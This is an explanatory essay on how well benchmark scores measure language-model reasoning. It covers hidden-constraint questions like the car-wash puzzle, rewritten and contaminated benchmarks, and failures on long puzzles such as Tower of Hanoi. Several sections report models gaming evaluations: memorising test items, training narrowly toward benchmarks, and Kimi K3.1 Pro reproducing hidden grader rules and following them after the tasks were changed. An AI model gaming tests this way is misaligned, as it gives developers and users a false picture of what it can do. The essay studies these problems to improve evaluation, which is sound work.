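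This method measures a model's immediate preference, because the model can't write out its reasoning first. Its ordinary answers can differ from that preference. In Wunderlich's test, which asked for reasoning, GPT-OSS-120B chose to drive in only one of ten runs.

A long distance is one more reason to drive, so a model's curve can slope even if the model gives the constraint enough weight to be right at every distance. In a similar test, Li and colleagues varied the price at a cheaper shop that couldn't provide the service the customer needed. Five of six models chose the right shop at every price, although price still affected their scores. The models seem to treat a constraint as one reason among several, even when it should rule an option out.

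### Do better prompts repair the failure?

Telling a model how to approach the car-wash question can make it answer correctly. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the car wash 100 metres away. Without special instructions, the model recommended driving, the correct answer, in none of 20 runs. When Jo told it to describe the situation, the task, the action and the result in turn, it recommended driving in 17 of 20 runs.

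In Jo's 17 successful runs, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while in the three failures it described the task as getting the person there. Writing down the goal seems to have made the need for the car explicit before the model chose whether to drive. But Jo tested only a question for which driving is correct, so the instructions might also have made the model choose driving for a trip to buy a gift card.

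The repair also depends on what else is in the prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 runs when it received only these instructions, but in between 0 and 30 percent of runs when they were part of a longer prompt from a working product.

Li and colleagues gave four models both versions of the CORE-100 questions and told them to think step by step, to list the conditions necessary for the goal, or to break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations of model and prompt raised selectivity by more than chance could easily explain. That was DeepSeek-R1, which gained 0.041 when told to break the goal into steps. Selectivity fell in six combinations.

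Listing the necessary conditions raised the share of HOB prompts that GPT-5.4 answered correctly in all ten runs from 65.8 to 74.8 percent. But on CORE-100, it hardly changed GPT-5.4's accuracy when the constraint applied and increased needless caution by about five points, so selectivity fell. The reason for the different results is uncertain. On HOB, the prompt also helped GPT-5.4 when the constraint was absent, so it did not simply make the model more cautious there. The two benchmarks differ in their questions, answer format and scoring.

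With another prompt, the models had to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy barely changed on questions where the constraint applied, but when the constraint was absent, the share of cautious answers rose by 31 percentage points and selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53. An ordinary test that included only the first kind of question would miss this change.

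Grading can go wrong in a similar way. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade answers whose correctness they already knew. When the grading instructions described the original constraint, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the versions without the constraint as wrong. When it was given only the question, the correct answer and the response being graded, it graded all 480 answers correctly.

### Is the car-wash question fair?

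Ambiguity about the car's location can't explain most of the failures that Jo recorded. Critics object that the question never says where the car is, and walking would be right if the car were already at the car wash. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* reports complaints that the example is unclear, and suggests that odd answers to deliberately murky questions are unsurprising. But when Jo's prompt stated that the user was at home and the car was parked in the driveway, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended driving in only 6 of 20 runs.

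Stating the constraint itself helps more. Li and colleagues added a clause stating the constraint to the CORE-100 questions, such as that the couch was too heavy to carry. Llama 4 Scout's accuracy rose from 80 to 97 percent. An irrelevant clause of similar length, about the colour of the couch's cover, made almost no difference. The model could evidently use the constraint once the question stated it, so its main difficulty was inferring the constraint when it was unstated.

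People also find the question harder than its reputation suggests. Wunderlich had the data company Rapidata put it to 10,000 people, with "walk" and "drive" as the choices, and only 71.5 percent chose "drive". Some may have answered carelessly, but random clicking alone would explain the result only if 57 percent of the participants did it. More likely, some people also saw the short distance and overlooked the car.

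More than a quarter of people also answered "walk", so one such answer from a model is weak evidence that it can't reason. But nobody asked these people about the gift card, so the human result, like an ordinary model test, doesn't show how many chose to drive because the car had to be there.

The question has also become less useful because it is well known. Marina Danilevsky, a researcher at IBM, said the viral examples no longer work because "It's been learned." Opper later invited models to vote on the question, and one supported driving partly by citing reports that leading models pass the test.

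### Wider tests of hidden requirements

Tang's BrainBench extends the idea to 100 short questions of 20 kinds. One asks whether to walk or sail to a dock 100 metres along the shore to have a boat repaired. Another asks whether someone whose internet connection is down should search online for help or call the provider. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, which lets it reason at length before answering, scored highest of eight models, at 80.3 percent. The models averaged 40 percent on questions like the one about the boat.

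These results show that the car-wash failure was not limited to one question. But BrainBench has no matching questions without the hidden requirement, so the results don't show how often the correct answers depended on that requirement. Tang also had no human comparison group, and BrainBench has only five questions for each kind of problem. Tang reports ten runs per question, but the published totals correspond to three.

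Chris Hay, another IBM researcher, said that the models failing the car-wash question were typically small or had their "thinking" switched off. But extended thinking raised overall BrainBench scores by only 3.3 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 for Claude Opus 4.6. On the five questions about hidden physical requirements, GPT-5.4 gained 13 points and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7, but if each model answered each question three times, that is only two more correct answers out of 15 for GPT-5.4 and one fewer for Claude Opus 4.6.

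*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat newer models on SaliTrap, a set of 1,145 requests that can't be carried out. A user might give numbers that invite a calculation and ask for a plan to carry water with a slotted spoon. To pass, a model had to point out the problem and not produce a plan that ignored it. Claude Opus 4.7 passed on 54.8 percent of the requests and GPT-5.5 on 45.5 percent. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had the highest selectivity on CORE-100, passed on only 14.4 percent.

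DeepSeek's results on the two tests may differ so much because the tests require different responses. CORE-100 offers two actions, one of which satisfies the constraint, so a model never has to reject the request. On SaliTrap, it has to object without being prompted. In a third of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro recognised the problem but still went along with the request. Wu, Xue and colleagues retested such cases with four other models, asking about the relevant fact without the misleading task. The models then answered correctly in more than 90 percent of the cases they had failed, which suggests that they mostly had the knowledge but didn't apply it.

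They also found that warning a model to check whether a task is possible greatly reduced the failures. But their main results don't include matching tasks that are possible, which leaves open whether the warning also makes models reject reasonable requests. Testing that would require paired questions.

SaliTrap scores are poor estimates of how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers rewrote requests to hide the problem better when a strong model spotted it, and favoured versions that caused severe failures. They describe the benchmark as a way to expose weaknesses. Danilevsky doubts the value of setting out to make a model give an unwanted answer, saying "You can make a person do that." But real requests can have the same structure. Li and colleagues give the example of a nearby pharmacy that can't fill a prescription, where advice based only on distance would send someone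 to the wrong place. Measuring how often this happens would require a sample of questions that people actually ask.

Neither CORE-100 nor SaliTrap includes results for GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon did well on Humanity's First Exam, but the exam's variants are meant to keep the logic of the original question, so they don't test whether a model changes its answer when the logic changes.

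## Do scores hold when a benchmark is rewritten?

Most published scores come from large benchmarks without minimal pairs. A researcher who doubts one of those scores can rewrite the whole benchmark and test the models again. If a model does worse on the new version, researchers usually conclude that it had memorised the old one.

Scores can fall on a rewritten benchmark because the model had seen the original questions in training. By late 2026, researchers had found some models writing out test questions word for word. But scores also fall when the new questions are harder or less clear. This seems to explain most of the best-known drop, which occurred when an irrelevant clause was added to school mathematics problems.

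### Three kinds of rewrite

Suppose a benchmark contains the problem "Mia packs 6 boxes of 8 candles and sells 5 boxes. How many candles are left?" The answer is 8. A researcher could rewrite it in three ways:

| Rewrite | Example | What stays the same | What a drop suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh replica | A bus with 40 seats carries 3 groups of 11. How many seats are empty? (7) | The skill, style and difficulty | The model had trained on the original questions |
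| Renumbered or reworded copy | Omar packs 9 crates of 7 jars and sells 4 crates. How many jars are left? (35) | The logic of each question | The model relied on the original names, numbers or wording |
| Changed requirement | Mia packs 6 boxes of 8 candles and sells 5 candles. How many candles are left? (43) | The setting and most of the wording | The model solved the original question instead |

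Each comparison assumes that the rewrite is no harder than the original. This assumption is easiest to defend when only the numbers change, though awkward numbers can make the arithmetic harder. It is weakest when the rewrite changes what the problem requires, because that also changes the logic.

The comparisons also detect different kinds of training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) calls contamination "benchleaking" and benchmark-targeted training "benchmaxxing". Benchmaxxing can include training a model on similar problems, tuning it to the expected answer format, or guessing what the grader rewards. A fresh replica should reveal benchleaking but may not reveal benchmaxxing, which also helps with new questions in the same style.

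*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) studies training questions that are equivalent to test questions but worded very differently. Standard filters check for matching text, so they miss these questions. When the researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 and Qwen models on such equivalents, the models also improved on other questions from the same benchmark, but not on related benchmarks. Training on non-equivalent questions about similar topics had no such effect. At realistic rates of contamination, the equivalents could raise scores on the unseen questions as much as exact copies did.

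A good replica closely resembles a set of unseen questions from the same benchmark, so a model with this kind of training could keep its score on the replica without being any better at the skill in general. Detecting that requires a different test of the same skill.

### A new copy of a school mathematics test

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested models on GSM1k, a replica of GSM8K, the benchmark of school-level word problems. People wrote about 1,200 new problems for it without help from language models. The researchers matched the two sets on the number of steps and on how often people solved the problems. Models scored up to about eight percentage points lower on the new problems, and some model families did worse at almost every size. The leading models showed little or no drop.

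Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, changed one number in each of 1,200 GSM8K problems and recalculated the answers. Most models scored about the same on the changed problems as on the originals, so they could not have been relying much on memorised answers.

Yet many of these models did badly when Hosseini and colleagues joined two problems. In one example, there are 27 unicorns, a third of them live in the Scottish Highlands, and two thirds of those are female. The number of female Scottish unicorns, 6, becomes the size of Peter's locker in cubic inches in the second problem. Peter's locker is a quarter as big as Zack's, which is half as big as Timothy's, so Timothy's is 48 cubic inches.

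If a model solves 90 percent of each set separately and its errors are independent, it should solve about 81 percent of the pairs (0.9 × 0.9). GPT-4o scored 1.1 points below the figure expected from its separate scores, while GPT-4o mini scored 14.2 points below and Google's Gemma 2 9B scored 37.3 points below. Some models failed first problems that they had solved alone. Because models had little trouble with the problems with changed numbers, Hosseini and colleagues attribute the gaps to distraction by the extra text and weak reasoning on the second problem, rather than to leaked questions.

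They also deliberately produced the effect of narrow practice by fine-tuning Gemma 2 27B on GSM8K's training problems, which are separate from its test problems. For the first 100 steps, the model improved on both the ordinary test and the joined problems. Between steps 100 and 400, its score on the ordinary test kept rising while its score on the joined problems fell. No test questions had leaked, and a replica of GSM8K would probably not have revealed this effect.

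### The irrelevant clause

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with changeable names and numbers, then filled them in to make 5,000 questions. Models' scores varied noticeably between sets of names and numbers, and tended to fall when the numbers changed. The researchers took this as a sign that the models were matching patterns instead of reasoning.

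The most quoted result in "GSM-Symbolic" came from adding a clause with a number that was supposed to have no bearing on the answer. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9 to 63.0 percent, and the largest drop for any model was 65 points. The argument was that a model that understood the problem would have ignored the clause.

A rerun in March 2026 found a different explanation. Apple had not released the questions with the added clauses, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write new ones based on the published examples. Across all 945 usable questions, the models lost about as much accuracy as in the original study. But many of the new clauses were arguably relevant. In a question about basketball scores, for example, one clause said that three of a player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers". A careful reader would change the total and be marked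 wrong.

GPT-5.5 then filtered the 945 questions, keeping only the 117 whose clauses it classified as truly irrelevant. One of these questions included the detail that four of the boys were siblings of some of the girls, which doesn't change any count. On the 117 questions, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 0 to 2 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

GPT-4o lost a lot of accuracy on the full set and almost none on the filtered one. For this model, at least, improvements to the model can't explain the difference, because the rerun used the version that was current when Mirzadeh and colleagues published their study.

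However, the filter may have made the test too easy. Clauses that GPT-5.5 confidently calls irrelevant may also be easy to ignore, and more tempting clauses would expose a careless model. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.6, was less strict and kept 36 percent of the questions, but the drops in score were still too small to distinguish from zero. The two judges often disagreed, which shows how hard it is to decide what counts as irrelevant. With 117 questions, the rerun could have missed a real drop of a few points, but not a drop of 30 points.

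It also can't show that the original clauses were as ambiguous as the new ones, since nobody outside Apple has seen the full set. The similar drops on the unfiltered questions suggest they probably were. Either way, the original result is weak evidence that GPT-4o couldn't reason about school mathematics, and no evidence about the models of late 2026.

### When the old method stops working

In MATH-Perturb (2025), Huang and colleagues compared two kinds of rewrite. They took 279 of the hardest problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, and wrote two slightly changed versions of each, one that could still be solved by the original method and one that could not.

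OpenAI's o1-mini lost about 16 points on the problems that needed a new method, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking lost about 13. In some of the wrong solutions, the models applied the familiar method without checking whether it still worked, much as o1 gave the old solution to the Linda problem. But the edited problems were often harder too, since a short trick that solves the original may have no equally short replacement, so the size of the drop doesn't show how many errors came from reusing the familiar method. The solutions themselves are better evidence, because they can show a model using the old method on a problem where it can't work.

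### Removing the familiar names from code

The same questions apply to programming benchmarks, which companies now use to promote their models. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from public Python projects. The model receives a problem description and the project's code, and has to write a change that passes the project's tests. OpenAI released this version in August 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2026) cites flawed tests and contamination as the reasons.

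Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, first checked what models remembered by revealing each problem description bit by bit, without the code. People looked for details in the replies that the prompt had not supplied. Each model produced such details for more than 65 percent of the problems. That figure probably overstates how much of the benchmark had leaked into the training data, because a model that knows a popular project well could name the right file without having seen the fix. But for more than 18 percent of the problems, the models recalled parts of the fix or its tests.

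The researchers then disguised the problems in four ways. They reworded the descriptions, renamed everything that belonged to the project, changed the order of definitions within files, and rewrote some of the code to do the same thing differently. A class called "QuerySet", for example, might become "LedgerSuite". For the reordered and rewritten code, they ran the tests to confirm that the bug was still there and everything else still worked.

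| Model | Original | Description reworded | Names changed | All four changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 46.8% | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score fell further, from 56.7 to 42.3 percent, but on a different set of problems, the 300 with the strongest signs of leaked data.

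Rewording the description made almost no difference, so testing only that would have made the scores look sound. Renaming caused most of the drop in scores. In one problem from Django, a widely used web framework, the model went almost straight to the faulty file when the names were familiar and finished in 37 actions. With the names changed, it took 217 actions to reach the same fix.

But names also carry meaning. "QuerySet" tells a programmer roughly what the class does, whereas "LedgerSuite" is misleading, so the disguise could slow down someone who had never seen the project. The observed drop may therefore have two parts:

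drop = loss of familiarity + added difficulty

To separate the effects of memorisation and added difficulty, Chen, Yang and colleagues applied the same disguise to 110 problems reported after GPT-5.4 mini's release. The model can't have memorised these problems, so any drop in its score should come from added difficulty. It solved 17.3 percent of them both with and without the disguise.

This control is the best feature of the study, but it is small. GPT-5.4 mini solved only 19 of the 110 problems. Losing the same proportion of its successes as on SWE-bench Verified would have meant losing four or five problems, and chance could mask a drop that small. The number of actions is stronger evidence. The disguise made the model use 76 percent more actions on SWE-bench Verified, but only 8 percent more on the newer problems. If the new names were simply confusing, the two increases should have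 been more similar, although the newer problems also came from other projects, which might explain some of the difference.

### MaxxBench and the missing control

The disguised problems kept their original requirements, but MaxxBench, published by Gavin Lo and Justin Lo in October 2026, changes the requirements of existing tasks. It is based on DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks across 91 public projects. According to Epoch AI, the DeepSWE tasks were written from scratch and their solutions were never added to the projects, which limits contamination. Lo and Lo altered the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks, for instance by requiring lowercase filenames, and updated the tests to match. They reported that these small changes sharply lowered many agents' scores.

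Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison with two models:

| Model | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 |

They suggest that the models may have overfitted to the benchmark, learning features of its tasks that don't carry over to others. This is plausible, because developers can generate practice tasks that resemble DeepSWE even if its solutions have never leaked, and they know that buyers look at such scores.

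The changed tasks could also just be harder, since an agent that overlooks an added requirement fails the whole task. Both models kept just over 80 percent of their original score. Lo and Lo's changes would have produced the same result if they made any competent agent fail a little under one in five of the tasks it would otherwise have passed, whatever it had trained on. With only two runs of each changed task, the small difference between the two drops is no evidence that Kimi had overfitted more.

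Researchers could run a control like the one for the disguised code by writing new tasks, keeping them private, changing half of them in the same ways and measuring how much accuracy the models lose. They could also test a model that finished training before DeepSWE appeared. If that model loses as much accuracy as the newer ones, the changes have made the tasks harder. If it loses much less, familiarity with the original tasks is the better explanation.

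The failed solutions would also be informative, because an agent that has practised the original task might still follow the old requirement, for example by producing filenames with capital letters.

### Test questions that a model can recite

Drops in scores are indirect evidence of contamination. Qin and colleagues also checked whether four base models, which had been through pre-training but not the later stages of training, would reproduce the test questions. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it answered. A base model usually continues the pattern by writing more questions in the same format. Sometimes these were real questions from the test, in their original order.

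Under their matching rule, a test item counts as leaked only if the model writes out the complete question, all its options or accompanying text, and the reference answer, together in a single item. Differences in capital letters and spacing don't matter, but a paraphrase or an equivalent answer doesn't count. For HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, the model has to reproduce the reference program itself, not just write one that works. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base did this for 96.3 percent of the problems. In one, it copied a typing error, "examble", from the original.

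The researchers then recalculated each model's scores with every leaked item marked wrong, which they call the Anti-Hack score. These are the results, with the averages taken over 20 benchmarks:

| Base model | HumanEval items leaked | GSM8K items leaked | Average score | Anti-Hack average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 6.7% | 5.1% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
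| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 73.8% | 4.4% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

ERNIE went from first place to last. It also reproduced hundreds of test questions exactly, which is very strong evidence that its training data contained them, because there is no other likely explanation. Matches on WinoGrande are weaker evidence because its sentences come in pairs that differ by one word, so a model that sees one can often write the other. All four models matched between 12.6 and 14.4 percent of it, including the two with few matches elsewhere, and Qin and colleagues don't count these matches as evidence.

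The Anti-Hack score is less useful as an estimate of what ERNIE can do. ERNIE's HumanEval score fell from 100 to 3.7 percent, but 96.3 percent of the items had leaked, so 3.7 percent was the highest score it could get. It solved all six of the problems it hadn't recited.

On GSM8K, which gives a larger sample, ERNIE scored 91.2 percent overall and had an Anti-Hack score of 17.2 percent. The Anti-Hack score credits only correct answers to items with no detected leak, which make up 19.9 percent of the test. ERNIE therefore solved about 86 percent of those items (17.2 / 19.9), compared with about 92 percent of the leaked ones. If the two groups are equally hard, leakage raised accuracy on the leaked items by about six points, far less than the 74-point gap between the overall and Anti-Hack scores.

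Even this comparison may overstate ERNIE's ability, because some of the apparently clean items may also have leaked. The strict rule misses reworded copies, and a model may have trained on a question without reproducing it in this particular test. A fresh replica of the benchmark would better measure how much the contamination helped.

Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail that includes checks for leaked data, any hidden requirements the tests assume, and a second score on a cleaned subset of the questions. For ERNIE on GSM8K, that second score would be about 86 percent, which is much more informative than either 91 or 17.

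### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the hidden rules

A model may also have learned a test's grading rules. In November 2026, Schaeffer and Räuker reported this about Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. As Qin and colleagues describe the report, the model's output included requirements found only in the hidden tests in 23.3 percent of its attempts. The output of its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When the experimenters edited a task to contradict one of these rules, Kimi K3.1 Pro still followed the old rule.

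Qin and colleagues ran their own version on Terminal-Bench 4.0. While solving tasks normally, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated apparent hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for Kimi K3. When the researchers wrote the start of the model's reasoning to get it to list the instructions it had received, Kimi K3.1 Pro included hidden rules in 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 of 66 for Kimi K3.

One task is to write a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. The instructions don't give the range of notes for each voice, but the model listed all four ranges that the hidden test checks. It could have partly guessed them, because music textbooks give conventional ranges for choral voices. The judge was also a language model, and the results for Kimi K3 suggest that the judge sometimes counts a reasonable guess as a hidden rule.

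Guessing is a less convincing explanation in another case, a task about radioactivity in food. Kimi K3.1 Pro considered adding a correction to its calculation, and had a physical reason to, but left it out because it wrongly concluded that its instructions prohibited it. The uncorrected answer fell within the hidden test's accepted range.

The edited tasks are the strongest evidence because they change little except the rule the model should follow. A model that inferred a sensible rule from the original task should drop it when the edited version contradicts it. If the model keeps following the old rule, that suggests the rule came from training. How the model learned it is less certain. The training data may have included the tests, or the model may have practised the tasks and learned the rule by being rewarded when its answers passed.

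### Why a score can't identify the reasoning

If a rewritten benchmark is clear and no harder than the original, a lower score on it shows that something specific to the original was helping the model. That could be memorised answers, familiar names or practice on very similar tasks. The model may still be able to reason about the problems. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed 68 percent of the changed MaxxBench tasks, and Xie and colleagues found that models could memorise logic puzzles while getting better at new ones.

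A stable score shows that the model didn't need whatever the researcher changed. If the numbers were changed, for instance, the model can't have been repeating stored answers. But it could have learned one fixed procedure for each of the 100 templates in GSM-Symbolic. Such a model would pass all 5,000 questions, whatever the names and numbers, and might still fail a problem that needed a new procedure. A stable score on questions rewritten to need different procedures would rule out that model, but not one that had also been trained on those kinds of changes.

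A stable score doesn't prove that the training data was clean either, because contamination raises a score only on questions the model would otherwise get wrong. ERNIE had memorised almost all of HumanEval, but it also solved every problem it hadn't recited, so it might do nearly as well on a replica.

Scores are ambiguous because they record only whether the final answer was right. A model can get 43 candles by subtracting 5 from 48, running a program or adapting a similar problem from its training, and all three get the same score. The most specific evidence about how these models worked came from other records: the old method in a MATH-Perturb solution, the 217 actions on the Django problem and the prohibition that Kimi K3.1 Pro attributed to its instructions.

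## Does failure on longer puzzles show a lack of reasoning?

When a puzzle takes many moves, a program can check each one and find the first mistake, which gives more information than a final score. Experimenters can also lengthen the puzzle without changing its rules. A model that solves the short version but fails the long one may lack a general method, or it may have one but make a mistake once in a thousand moves, and it scores zero in both cases.

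### Apple's four puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models at Apple on four puzzles whose size depends on a number *n*:

| Puzzle | Task | Length of the shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move *n* disks to another peg, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Make *n* red and *n* blue checkers in a row swap sides by sliding or jumping forwards | (*n* + 1)<sup>2</sup> − 1 moves |
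| River Crossing | Ferry *n* actors and their *n* agents across a river, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 crossings for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Restack *n* blocks, moving only the top block of a stack | Roughly proportional to *n* |

The experiments mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and compared DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with DeepSeek-V3, which answers without long working. They also included OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, without tools, and a simulator checked every move.

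On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On the largest, every model's accuracy fell to zero. The reasoning models wrote longer reasoning as the puzzles grew. Near the size at which their accuracy collapsed, they began to write less, even though they were mostly far below their length limit.

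Shojaee and colleagues read this as a limit on reasoning, partly because of two further results. When the prompt included an algorithm for solving the puzzle, the models still failed at about the same puzzle size. Claude also typically made about 100 correct moves on the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, but only about four in River Crossing with three pairs.

Gary Marcus goes further in the Communications of the ACM commentary, connecting the collapse to an argument he has made since 1998, that neural networks generalise within the range of their training data and tend to break down outside it. His early evidence came from much simpler networks, which failed at basic mathematics and sentence prediction. In a 1999 experiment, he found that seven-month-old infants could extrapolate in a way the standard networks of the time could not.

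The Apple results are compatible with this argument but don't test it directly. A written-out ten-disk solution is presumably much rarer on the web than a three-disk one, but it is also much longer, so familiarity and length change together. The models Apple tested did well on the smallest puzzles, as both explanations predict. Small networks trained only on four-letter strings failed on shorter strings too, so extra length can't explain all their failures.

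Marcus concedes that many people also fail with eight disks. He answers that artificial general intelligence should combine human adaptability with the reliability of a computer. That is a reasonable goal, but a system can be unreliable over hundreds of moves and still be able to reason.

### Was the test fair?

The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), most of which Claude Opus wrote. Malek and colleagues say it began as a joke, but they consider some of its objections legitimate.

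One objection is that the models ran out of tokens. At about ten tokens a move, the solution takes some 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and some 82,000 for 13, which is over the 64,000 limit. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks. But the models' accuracy was already collapsing at eight or nine disks, and the eight-disk solution takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen accepts this and suggests that models cut long answers short, citing one that wrote it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. This could explain unfinished lists of moves, but not the illegal moves that the simulator typically found around move 40 or 50 of the eight-disk puzzle.

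Lawsen also pointed out that six or more pairs can't cross the river in a boat that holds three, so Shojaee and colleagues had marked models wrong for not solving puzzles that have no solution. The revised study corrects this mistake by leaving those cases out. The mistake doesn't explain the collapse, though, because the models were already failing with three pairs, which can cross.

Changing the form of the answer made more difference. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. They nearly always got it right, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. The models evidently had a correct procedure, but they could have recited it, because the program is a standard exercise with many copies on the web. Writing the program also doesn't show that a model can carry out the procedure itself, which is what Apple tested.

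In *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) let models run code on River Crossing. Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini failed with five pairs and sometimes declared solvable puzzles "logically impossible". With tools, both o4-mini and GPT-4o solved the puzzles with two to five pairs, usually by breadth-first search. The same textbook method solved Sotala's sliding puzzle.

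A harder case had 20 pairs and a boat for four, which is too large for that search. GPT-4o wrote a program based on a faulty rule and presented its output as the solution. o4-mini's first plan was also faulty, but it simulated the plan, found the error and switched to a method that worked. One such method, which takes 37 crossings, is to repeatedly send two pairs across and have one pair bring the boat back, so no actor ever leaves their own agent. The correction is better evidence of reasoning than the standard Tower of Hanoi program, because o4-mini had to notice its plan was wrong. But this is a case study, so it doesn't show how often o4-mini would succeed.

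Shojaee and colleagues reply that tools would hide the ability they wanted to measure. That is fair, but excluding tools limits their conclusion to what models can do when they have to write out every move.

### One slip in a thousand moves

If a model makes each move correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of completing *m* moves without an error is *p*<sup>*m*</sup>. The Tower of Hanoi with ten disks takes 1,023 moves. At 99.9 percent accuracy per move, the chance of a flawless run is 0.999<sup>1,023</sup>, or about 36 percent.

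| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0% | 2% | 66% |

A model's success rate can therefore collapse between five and twelve disks even though its accuracy per move stays the same. Khan and colleagues criticise the Apple study for not comparing its results with this baseline.

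The comparison only partly supports the critics. An extra disk slightly more than doubles the number of moves, so a constant error rate per move would roughly square the chance of success. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2 percent of its attempts with eight disks, which predicts about 3 percent with nine, or less than one success in 25 attempts, and its accuracy did collapse at nine. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell faster than a constant error rate predicts. By Marcus's reading of Apple's charts, it solved a little under 80 percent with seven disks and almost none with eight, instead of the predicted 60 percent or so.

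Something must have made Claude's individual moves less reliable on the larger puzzle. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied how this can happen, using a task that needs no planning. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first step. But among those tested without writing out their working, even the best, Qwen3-32B, made an error within 15 steps more than half the time.

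Accuracy on each step also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of the models' earlier answers. Even with a fully correct record, models were less accurate at step 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy somewhat. Inserting more errors into the record reduced it further, except in reasoning models.

Neither effect explains Claude's collapse well. A single error fails the puzzle, and earlier errors can't cause the first one. Length can't be the whole reason either, because the first illegal move with eight disks usually came by about move 50, whereas Claude often got through all 127 moves with seven. More likely, the models approach a larger puzzle differently from the start, for example by tracking the disks less carefully. The drop in the amount of working would fit this, though the drop was smaller in Claude than in o3-mini.

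Shojaee and colleagues argue on other grounds that accumulated slips don't explain the collapse. They made DeepSeek-R1 choose the most probable token every time, and its accuracy still collapsed. This rules out unlucky random choices as the main cause, but slips could still accumulate because the most probable token can also be wrong. Each size of the Tower of Hanoi also has only one starting position, so a model without randomness gives essentially one answer per size.

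The strongest evidence for accumulated slips comes from removing them. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, completed the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They made a separate request for every move, containing only what the model needed for that move. They repeated each request until one answer led every other by *k* votes, and threw out answers with signs of trouble, such as a wrong format. If the right answer has probability *p* and competes with one wrong answer, it wins with probability:

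1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

If a model is right 99 percent of the time and an answer needs a lead of four votes to win, the wrong answer wins about once in 100 million moves, so a run of a million moves would have no errors about 99 percent of the time. Small models without long reasoning were accurate enough for this. Voting works only if the right move is also the most common answer, so most of the errors must have been occasional slips. But the experimenters had divided the task into steps themselves, so the result doesn't show that a model could organise such a long task unaided.

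### What other causes would look like

Accumulated slips leave a different pattern of errors from an unfamiliar length or a missing procedure:

| Cause | Accuracy of single moves | Typical errors | Effect of voting on each move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated slips | The same in short and long puzzles | Different moves go wrong in different runs | Large improvement |
| Unfamiliar length | Falls outside the usual range of lengths, sometimes from the first moves | Answers keep a familiar length or stop early | Helps if each request hides the length |
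| Missing procedure | Low even in short puzzles | The same wrong move keeps recurring, or the model goes in circles | Little or none |

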